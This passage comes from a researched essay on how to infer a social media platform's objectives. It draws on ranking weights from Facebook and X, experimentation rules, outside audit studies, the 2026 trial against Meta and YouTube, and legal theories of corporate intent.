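A social media platform's central program, the ranker, decides the order in which each person sees posts. Product teams adjust its settings to meet their targets, often every quarter, and managers run controlled experiments to decide which of those changes everyone will get. Creators and advertisers supply what the ranker chooses from, and they supply more of whatever pays. These four feedback loops run at different speeds and increase different quantities, so "the platform's objective" could refer to any of them.

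### Scoring two posts

A typical ranker predicts how likely a particular viewer is to take each of several actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action).

Suppose that post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from this viewer and a 1% chance of getting a comment. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, A wins by 0.11 to 0.06. If a comment is worth 30 likes, B wins by 0.64 to 0.40. The order flips when a comment is worth six likes, because

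0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.02w

when w = 6. The viewer and the predictions are the same throughout. "The ranker maximizes engagement" describes both orders equally well, so it can't tell us which post the viewer will see first.

The part of the program that makes the predictions is trained only to be accurate, like the critic in an actor-critic system. People choose the weights, usually to serve another goal. A team that wants people to open the app every day might find that they come back when friends comment on their posts, and so raise the weight on comments. The ranker maximizes the score under the current weights, while the team looks for the weights that bring the most people back. If comments stopped bringing people back, the ranker would still favor them until the team changed the weight.

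### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions." The feed would show more from friends and family and less from businesses and media. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable.

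*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, used internal documents to describe how this worked. Facebook measured success with a point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how the people involved were connected. The documents also showed a more practical motive, which was to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017.

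A long comment can be congratulations from a friend or an insult from a stranger. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread well, and that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

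Facebook revised the system several times. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the ranker expected to spread through long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for civic and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook also cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (The Washington Post, 2021). People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

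Both revisions were meant to reduce harmful content. The one that did not reduce activity applied everywhere, while the one that threatened the metric applied to only two topics. This is what we would expect if Facebook wanted less harm but wanted interactions more. Two decisions are weak evidence, though, especially when we know about them from documents that a former employee chose to copy.

### What X has published

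Facebook's ranking weights became public through a leak, while Twitter, now X, published its own in March 2023 along with much of its recommendation code. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet. A reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, or 75 times as much if the post's author responded to it. Documentation later quoted by Social Media Today gives an ordinary reply a weight of 13.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned that platforms change such weights often, and noted that Twitter's file had already changed once since its release. The code also omitted the data and the trained models, so outsiders could see the formula but could not calculate the probabilities that went into it.

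In January 2026, X released the code for a new system built around a model derived from its Grok language model. Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). But this time the weights were missing (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*). A release in May added a small trained model that anyone could run. Its documentation (X, 2026) gives the weighted-sum formula and lists the actions the model predicts, but not their weights.

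The weights finally appeared on August 13. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
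| Report | −234 |

With these weights, B scores 0.12 and A scores 0.10. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that the viewer will tap "not interested" on B, its score drops by 0.043 and it ranks below A.

Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If post A has a 0.005% chance of a report, the report term subtracts about 0.012 from its score, while the like term adds 0.05. According to another comment in the code, cited in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people do it. So we would need to know how often people do each action to work out X's values from the table.

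X also adjusts the scores after adding them up and then rearranges some posts, so the feed a person sees is not the one with the highest total score. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, a post from someone the viewer doesn't follow keeps only 75% of its score. If the viewer follows A's author but not B's, B drops to 0.09 and A ranks higher again. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%. Another step swaps some posts to add variety, and the advertising code can then move ordinary posts so that ads appear only next to suitable ones.

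### Who turns the dials

X has kept changing the weights since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the releases, the user Mick gives the penalty for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10% each, and the last is almost exactly 5%. These increases suggest that someone is adjusting the weight by hand and checking the result, although an automated search could move in the same steps.

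Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Mick says that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, and it does relative to a report or a mute, whose weights have not changed. But the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

X has explained some of its changes. In July 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a "small tweak" to make posts and replies more visible between people who follow each other. He said that replies had felt like a "battleground" full of strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. In the code, the tweak raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original. A friend's post with a 2% chance of a reply gets 0.40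 from that term instead of 0.10, while one with no chance of a reply still gets nothing from it. Zvi reports in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that the share of posts from followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in one person's feed.

Bier's explanation is about how the site feels to its users, but X could also have made the change because people who talk to friends visit more often. A team with either aim might have chosen a weight of 20, so the weights alone don't show X's aim. Knowing which measurement X was tracking when it decided to keep the change would help.

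### Climbing a hill that nobody chose

Large platforms usually settle such questions with a controlled experiment. They give a new version of the product to a random sample of users, leave the rest with the old one, and compare the two groups. Suppose Tarn's rule is to give everyone the new version if watch time is higher in the group that has it.

Tarn's staff propose 100 changes in a year. A designer wants larger buttons, an engineer wants faster loading, and a lawyer wants a shorter menu. None of them cares about watch time. By luck, half the changes would raise it by 1% and half would lower it by 1%. If Tarn adopted all 100, watch time would hardly move. Because it adopts only the 50 that did well, watch time rises by a factor of

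1.01^50 ≈ 1.64,

or 64%. A procedure like this is a hill-climber, since it takes any small step that leads upward and refuses the others. Alchian described an industry in which competition selects among firms that don't calculate. Here the company selects among its own changes, and it can do so every two weeks without anyone going bankrupt.

The changes also affect quantities that nobody measures. Suppose that 35 of the 50 successful changes each shorten viewers' sleep by one minute a night, and the other 15 each lengthen it by one minute. Viewers end up sleeping 20 minutes less a night, even though nobody proposed to keep them awake and no single experiment would have looked alarming.

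Tarn could test whether the rule is responsible by keeping the same staff and the same 100 proposals but adopting the changes that viewers rate most highly in a survey. If the product then develops in a different direction, the direction came from the rule, not from what the staff wanted.

This procedure can select the wrong changes. Random variation will make some useless changes look successful, and a two-week experiment will lead Tarn to reject a change that viewers take two months to appreciate. An experiment can also miss how creators respond. Suppose Tarn hides videos by beginners from 1% of its viewers, who then watch slightly more. The beginners barely notice, because the other 99% can still find their videos. Once Tarn hides the videos from everyone, many beginners quit, and a few years later Tarn is short of experienced creators. The experiment correctly measured what viewers do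 when the supply of videos stays the same, but adopting the change reduced the supply.

### Guardrails, lawyers and owners

Companies often add guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. Tarn might adopt a change only if it raises watch time and keeps any increase in complaints within a set limit. This resembles Simon's description of a goal as a set of constraints, and it rules out a change that raises watch time by angering viewers. But small losses can add up. If every change may reduce the number of viewers who return each month by up to 0.1%, 50 changes could reduce it by almost 5% without any of them breaking the rule. A company can catch this by keeping a group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else.

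Twitter's 2023 code counted posts by Democrats and Republicans separately. CSMaP raised the possibility that the company used these statistics when deciding which changes to ship. If so, they were a kind of guardrail. The code doesn't show whether a change that favored one party was ever rejected.

Legal requirements can change what a platform does without any experiment. JOPR found a filter in X's code that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law during the 2026 elections. DiResta and Kramer (2026) note in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, yet it agreed to new features for teenagers when it faced nearly all the state attorneys general. Someone who knew only Meta's metrics would have had little reason to expect the agreement.

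An executive can do the same less formally. In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in *Platformer* that Musk was angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had far more views than his own, and that engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Experimental results are unlikely to have justified this change. Facebook's leaders also went against a metric, but in a less personal way, when they chose to show fewer viral videos. In early 2018, they told investors that this had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook could not have adopted the change for its immediate effect on time spent, but it might have expected people to tire of viral videos and made the change to increase time spent in later years.

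### Creators learn the formula

In the earlier example of posts A and B, suppose a comment is worth 30 likes. A's creator sees B doing better and adds a question that is sure to start an argument. The chance of a like falls from 10% to 8%, but the chance of a comment rises from 1% to 3%, so A's score rises from 0.40 to 0.98, above B's 0.64. If B's creator does the same, neither gains much over the other, and viewers see arguments under both posts. The ranker still predicts comments accurately, but a comment has become a worse sign that people like what they see. The multitask model predicts a similar drift, because creators put their effort into what the formula counts.

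This can happen quickly. Two days after X's weights appeared, the marketing firm Foreground Digital was advising readers to make posts that people forward. By December, according to Mick, X's code referred to a check for "copy link bait" and to labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X writes that when a post gets the reply label, predicted replies no longer count toward its rank. Mick could not confirm that the labels affect the feed yet, because the public code is missing one switch.

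X shares revenue with some creators, which gives them a second reason to adapt. EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators* reports that in April 2026 X cut payments to accounts that flood the feed with reposts and clickbait. Bier said X would not limit these accounts' reach but would not pay for manipulation. The policy leaves the ranking formula in place and tries to change creators' incentives.

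Ordinary users adapt to the ranking system too. Zvi calls engagement a "terrible proxy target," partly because people who know how the feed works have to treat every like as an instruction to the ranker. Someone who enjoys one video of a street fight may avoid clicking "like" because they don't want the feed to show them many more.

Advertisers do not need to study the formula, because they can spend their money elsewhere. The loss of advertising was enough to make Tarn's engineers overrule the ranker on the rain recordings, even though the ranker was doing exactly what its code required.

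### Which loop sets the objective

The ranking formula is the best guide to what someone will see in the next few minutes, but a poor guide to what the platform will do next year, because staff treat the weights as means to an end and replace them when they stop working. Creators also strongly affect what people see, but each pursues their own audience or income, and the platform changes the rules when their efforts threaten something it wants more.

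The rule for adopting changes, including its guardrails, is a better candidate for the platform's objective than the ranking weights. Suppose someone at Tarn secretly halved the weight on comments, and fewer people came back each day. If Tarn adopts changes based on daily visitors, its experiments would favor anything that brought people back, whether or not it involved comments. The number of visitors would probably recover, as an effective objective should, though the weights might never return to their old values. Facebook's point system played this role when Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a safety measure if that meant lower point totals.

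But Facebook had adopted that point system only two years earlier, so the system can't explain why the company chose it. We would better predict a platform's behavior over several years by asking what makes executives replace one metric with another. At Facebook in 2018, the decline in interactions seems to have been part of the reason. At Tarn, the reason would be a fall in revenue. Where an owner intervenes often and for changing reasons, as Musk did in 2023, there may be no stable objective above the metrics, and knowing the owner's current complaints is more useful.

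As long as popular videos also bring people back and sell advertisements, all these loops favor the same videos, so the best evidence of what a platform pursues comes from the times when they conflict. X's public code is of limited use here because it contains the weights but not the experiment results or the reasons for adopting a change. Readers can work out why one post ranked above another in August, but not why the penalty for "not interested" was 10% larger by the end of September.

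## What audits and internal documents reveal about platforms' objectives

Outsiders rarely see the experiments a platform runs on itself or its reasons for adopting a change. As partial substitutes, researchers can run their own experiments on what people see, and lawsuits can force a company to hand over its emails and plans. The experiments measure a feed's effects on people and the documents record what executives asked for, but the platform's effective objective could differ from both.

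### Asking Twitter's users what they wanted

Twitter's ranker chose posts by predicting whether people would react to them, but people also react to posts they would rather not see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the ranker's choices with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through all these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

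Readers rated the ranker's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average.) But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranker's political posts also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its posts left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

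These results count against the idea that Twitter's ranker selected political posts to match what users said they wanted. They fit the idea that it selected them to increase engagement, especially since Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement was not the only influence on the feed, though. That same month, engineers reportedly multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000.

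Milli and colleagues knew that platforms test rankers partly by whether people come back, and assumed that people come back to a site that makes them feel good. So they expected Twitter's ranked posts to make readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, but readers felt more of all four emotions. Twitter may still have been pursuing return visits, if anger also brings people back. Predicting what a feed will contain from a platform's objective therefore also requires knowing how people respond.

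Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed for each person from the ten posts that person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So a platform that gave people what they asked for might still show them many hostile posts. However, the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, and a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from the other side.

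### Rearranging X's feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) went further in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* by changing what people saw. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed an extension that rearranged their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model flagged posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. In one group, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In another, it added more of them.

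After a week, people in the first group felt about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people in the second felt about two and a half degrees colder. This is good evidence that such posts affect people, but it doesn't show that X wanted its users to dislike each other. A system can reliably produce an effect that isn't its purpose, as New York's buses do when they emit carbon dioxide.

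The effect on engagement is better evidence of X's objective. If hostile posts keep people on the site, a ranker that optimizes for engagement will promote them even if nobody at X cares about hostility. In their 2024 draft, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. But the version in *Science* found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. That result makes it plausible that the hostility was a side effect of optimizing for engagement.

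*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, complicates this account. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. One ranking promoted posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They also reduced active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X.

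If X's ranker had been literally maximizing time spent, outsiders should not have been able to increase it. X may have had a different objective, or it may have been pursuing time spent without finding the best way to increase it. The gain was small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same rankings might have reduced use on phones. Stray and colleagues also found that participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on social media, so people who spend more time on a site may not be getting more out of it.

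### Whether X favors conservatives on purpose

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed as X designed it. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. The main results cover 4,965 people.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became somewhat more conservative. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change in their views.

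Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranker was turned off. If so, an experiment that only turns a ranker off can miss much of its influence. The people who originally chose the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Conservative posts were about 20% more common in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. The ranker may have been promoting popular posts that happened to lean right, rather than conservative views themselves, since posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.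 *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of the site before it became X, also questions whether the ranker favored right-leaning accounts for their politics. It suggests that they may have posted more agitating content or received attention from Musk.

One could separate these explanations by comparing conservative and liberal posts for which the ranker predicts the same reactions from the same person. If the conservative post usually ranks higher, something other than engagement is raising it. If neither side usually ranks higher, the tilt comes from what people react to. Nobody outside X could have run this test in 2023, because the company had not published the trained models that make the predictions.

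### When X changed its own ranker

All these experiments measured how people responded when researchers changed the feed. A better test of a platform's objective would be to change how people respond and see whether the platform changes the feed. Outsiders can seldom do that, but they can observe what a platform does when it learns something new about its users.

In the fall of 2024, a Stanford team collected the feeds of 715 X users and asked them about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with users' values were more likely to reach their ranked feeds than posts that matched them. Replies were the likely cause. People tended to like and repost what they agreed with but reply to what they didn't, and the ranker seemed to give replies a lot of weight, although they made up only 6.8% of interactions.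 The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations.

Nikita Bier, who had by then left his job as X's head of product, answered that this was no longer true. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more "ragebait," meaning posts that provoke anger. He credited July's extra weight on replies to friends with reducing it by an order of magnitude. (Bier called this a 15-fold boost, though in the published code the weight rises by 15, from 5 to 20.)

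If Bier is right, X found a way to get replies with much less anger and adopted it, as we would expect if the anger was a side effect. But he did not say what happened to visits or time spent. If they rose, a company that cared only about engagement would have made the same change. If they fell and X kept the change anyway, that would be evidence that X was willing to give up some engagement to make its users less angry.

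### Minutes as a target or a proxy

Internal documents can fill in what Bier left out, and a trial in Los Angeles made some of Meta's public in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health problems worse. She sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

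Jurors saw a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg sought a 12% increase in the time people spent on Meta's products. They also saw later "milestones" that had average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta's teams no longer have goals for time spent, and that time spent is a proxy for how much value people get.

The plaintiff argued that Meta aimed in 2015 to increase the time people spent on its apps, and that the milestones continue this policy under another name. Her lawyers linked the aim to features such as autoplay, which they said keep people watching longer and less intentionally. According to Zuckerberg, Meta tries to make its products useful, and people spend more time on them when they are. On his account, the milestones would record how much use Meta expected if its products improved.

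The email is strong evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted in 2015, because he was telling his own staff what to aim for, but it is weaker evidence about Meta today. His testimony describes the present, but he gave it while Meta was on trial. The milestones are recent, and Meta did not write them for the jury, but a company can predict that use will grow without making anyone responsible for achieving that growth.

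The way managers respond to a shortfall would help to distinguish a target from a forecast. Suppose Instagram had planned for 44 minutes of use a day and reached only 42. If the managers lowered the next year's figure, 44 was a forecast, but if they told their teams to make up the missing two minutes, it was a target, whatever they called it.

A target can also be a proxy. Tarn's managers could reward engineers for raising watch time because they sincerely think it reflects what viewers value. The harder question is what Meta does when time spent and value come apart, and it matters whose value is meant, since minutes could be a proxy for what users value or for advertising revenue. Suppose Meta tests three changes to Instagram:

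| Change | Minutes per day | Users' ratings of the app | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder to stop at midnight | Fall | Rise | Falls |
| More shopping links in the feed | Fall | Fall | Rises |
| Videos that keep playing after people fall asleep | Rise | Fall | Falls |

If Meta wants minutes for their own sake, it will adopt only the sleeping videos. If it uses them as a proxy for what users value, it will adopt only the reminder, and if it uses them as a proxy for revenue, only the shopping links. Most real changes would be less informative because they would raise or lower minutes, user value and revenue together.

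In late 2017, Facebook began to show fewer viral videos, which reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. Interpreting that decision requires knowing what the staff predicted for later years as well as what happened in the first few weeks.

A few documents from a trial can't establish a platform's objectives, because each side's lawyers choose the ones that help their case. A list of every change that Meta tested in a year would be better evidence, particularly if it included the proposals that Meta rejected because they reduced time spent.

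### What the jury decided

On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to Good Morning America (2026), the jury held Meta responsible for 70% of the damages and YouTube for 30%.

A person or company can be negligent without aiming to cause harm. A driver who speeds to get to work on time may be negligent without trying to hit anyone. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked jurors seven questions, none of them about what YouTube was trying to achieve. One question was whether YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors. Jurors could answer yes even if they thought nobody at YouTube had known.

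To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that it did. Malice in California law includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, as well as intending to injure them. The verdict is therefore consistent with a company wanting people to use its platform more and not caring enough about the harm. It doesn't imply that either company would have harmed K.G.M. if it could have had the same use without doing so.

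Both companies asked for a new trial, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube filed one on July 13. Two days later, Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* that YouTube's lawyers had not yet submitted their arguments. The result could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

### The case against the verdict

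Google says the case misunderstands YouTube, which it describes as a streaming platform, not a social media site. That distinction is relevant to whether evidence about Instagram applies to YouTube, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about autoplay, because streaming services use autoplay too.

The more important objection concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to avoid it by focusing on design, but throughout the trial the companies' lawyers questioned whether the evidence involved content the law protects. Design and content are hard to separate. Autoplay keeps people watching only if they like the next video, so a complaint about autoplay is partly a complaint about the videos. The plaintiff can reply that YouTube, not the uploaders, decided that the next video would start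 automatically. The feature and the videos can both cause the same hour of viewing, and the courts have to decide whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its part.

Critics can also cite the experiments on feeds. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being when people switched X's ranked feed on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from changing the ranking on three platforms for months. These results should make people more cautious about blaming a ranking program for a user's unhappiness. But they are averages for adults, and Gauthier's participants had a mean age of about 50, so they can't rule out serious harm to a small number of children. The experiments also left people on the platforms and didn't test autoplay. A direct test would be to turn off autoplay for a random group of teenagers and follow their sleep and mood for a year. Meta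 and YouTube could run it far more easily than any outside researcher, and how they responded to the results would be evidence of their objectives.

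## How people and courts attribute purposes to companies

Many laws apply only to someone who acted intentionally, knowingly or dishonestly, so some cases against companies depend on what the company was trying to achieve. The jurors who found Meta and YouTube negligent did not have to decide this. People also often judge companies' intentions outside court, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

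### Why people's impressions are weak evidence

For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits, but in one the program will also harm the environment and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The program goes ahead and has the predicted effect. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally.

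The chairman is equally indifferent to the environment in both stories, so the different answers can't come from a difference in what he was pursuing. They seem to depend on whether the effect was bad. The philosopher Richard Holton defends the majority's answers, arguing that someone who knowingly violates a norm violates it intentionally, whereas someone conforms to a norm intentionally only if the norm guides them. If Holton is right, people are using the word "intentionally" sensibly, but we still can't infer the chairman's objective from their answers.

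In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Knobe and Jesse Prinz had people rate on a seven-point scale how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People readily accepted that Acme Corp. intends to release a product or wants to change its image, but they found it odd to say that it is experiencing great joy. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people grant companies intentions but not feelings. However, the two "upset" sentences are not a fair comparison, because only the first specifies what the company is upset about. Adam Arico later found that people are more willing to accept sentences about a company's feelings when they include that kind of context.

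People who say that Acme wants something might only be talking about its staff. Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (2014). In their first experiment, participants sometimes attributed a belief or desire to a group while denying that any of its members had it. In the second, participants lay in a brain scanner while they read about what individuals and groups thought, or predicted what they would do. Regions that are active when people think about other minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded about as strongly to groups as to individuals. So people probably use some of the same mental processes to think about both. This doesn't show whether groups have minds.

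Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012) that the more mind people attributed to a group as a whole, the less they attributed to its members. People also held groups with more mind more responsible for their collective actions. Real organizations don't require this trade-off, since a company can have a strict procedure for reaching collective decisions and still employ people who think carefully about them. But someone who gets used to saying "Tarn wants revenue" may overlook the sales director who complained about the rain recordings.

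People also see purposes where there are none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as if they were alive. If people would call an effect intended in almost any case, their judgment is weak evidence that it was. Suppose 90% of people would say a company intended some harm if it did, and 75% would say so if it did not. One person saying so should then multiply the odds that the company intended the harm by only 90/75, or 1.2, and a thousand people who had read the same news story would add little more.

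### Looking for a guilty person

Courts have usually asked what some person in a company wanted, rather than what the company itself wanted. Under the identification doctrine, which English judges developed, a company has a guilty state of mind only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" has one. In practice, only the board and a few very senior people qualify. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop ran out of the discounted washing powder it was advertising and charged a customer full price. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was not Tesco's directing mind, so the manager's failure to check the shelves did not count as Tesco's own, and the company escaped conviction.

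The doctrine suits a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, describes how it fails in a large one. One of her examples is the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from figures that banks submitted. A defendant from Barclays said at trial that colleagues across the trading floor asked for figures that suited them, and that he had learned the practice from his mentors. Prosecutors charged individuals but said they could not charge Barclays because they had too little evidence against anyone senior enough. A company also benefits under the doctrine if it keeps bad news from its directors.

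The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 expanded companies' criminal liability. Under the Act, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Act defines senior managers by their role in running a substantial part of the business, whatever their title. Law360's *UK identification doctrine* (2025) criticized a later Bill that would extend the rule to every kind of offence, and called for a requirement that the manager intended to benefit the company. Without that requirement, a company could be guilty of a crime that a manager committed against its interests.

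Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad, U.S. federal courts have imputed the intent of employees of any rank to the company if they acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. An appeals court approved the instruction to the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

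Adding up what employees know can attribute to a company a belief that none of them holds. Suppose one employee at Tarn knows that viewers sleep through the rain recordings, and another knows that Tarn has promised advertisers that someone is awake to see every advertisement. The American rule would treat Tarn as knowing that it was breaking its promise, even if the two employees had never met. That seems fair if Tarn kept them apart on purpose, but harsh if neither had any reason to mention what they knew. The rule treats both cases alike unless the court also examines how information moves around the company.

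### Systems intentionality

Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, thinks courts should examine that kind of arrangement, an approach she calls systems intentionality. In her view, a corporation's systems, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and constitute it, because a corporation has no brain in which a further intention could be hidden. A system is an organized way of doing something. A policy is more general, and a practice is a habit that develops informally and that employees eventually teach to newcomers. A board vote still counts, because the board is one of the company's systems for making decisions.

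Bant explains the idea with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake and must know roughly what goes into it. This is true whether a food processor or a daydreaming assistant does the mixing. If pancakes come out the first time, the cook may have made a mistake. But a cook who keeps making pancakes and starts to sell them is using a pancake recipe, even if the recipe card in the kitchen is for a cake.

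Several rules follow for companies:

- Conduct: a company that runs a system intends the conduct that the system coordinates.
- Results: a court may find that the company also intended a result if the system is of a kind to produce it and always or usually does.
- Knowledge: the company knows the features of the system that it needs to know to operate it.
- Mistake: a company that blames an error has to show that the system failed to work according to its terms, for instance because someone left out a step.
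- Recklessness: a company is reckless if it goes ahead unreasonably when the risk is obvious from the system's design, or when harm keeps occurring and it does nothing.

To apply these rules, a court needs to know how the company actually operates. Useful evidence includes sales scripts, commissions, default settings, and what happened after customers complained. A written policy may be only a claim about how the company operates. Bant cites an Australian inquiry which found that Crown, a casino operator, had a "responsible gaming" policy but in practice pursued profit regardless of the consequences.

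The rule about results comes close to Stafford Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does, and is open to the same objection. Buses always emit carbon dioxide, so a court that applied the rule mechanically could find that a bus company intends to pollute. Bant says only that a court may find that a company intends such results, leaving judges to decide when to do so.

### How Captain Cook College removed its safeguards

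Two judges used reasoning like Bant's in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which taught vocational courses online. The government paid the college's fees for each student still enrolled on a "census date", and the student then owed the government those fees plus 20%. Recruiters signed up most of the students and earned a fifth of the fee for each one who stayed past that date (Ashurst, *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*).

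According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, the college originally had two safeguards. Two days after a student enrolled, an admissions officer other than the recruiter called to check that the student understood the debt and was suited to the course. Staff also monitored attendance in the first weeks and withdrew anyone who was inactive online and could not be reached. With both safeguards in place, about half the students left before the census date.

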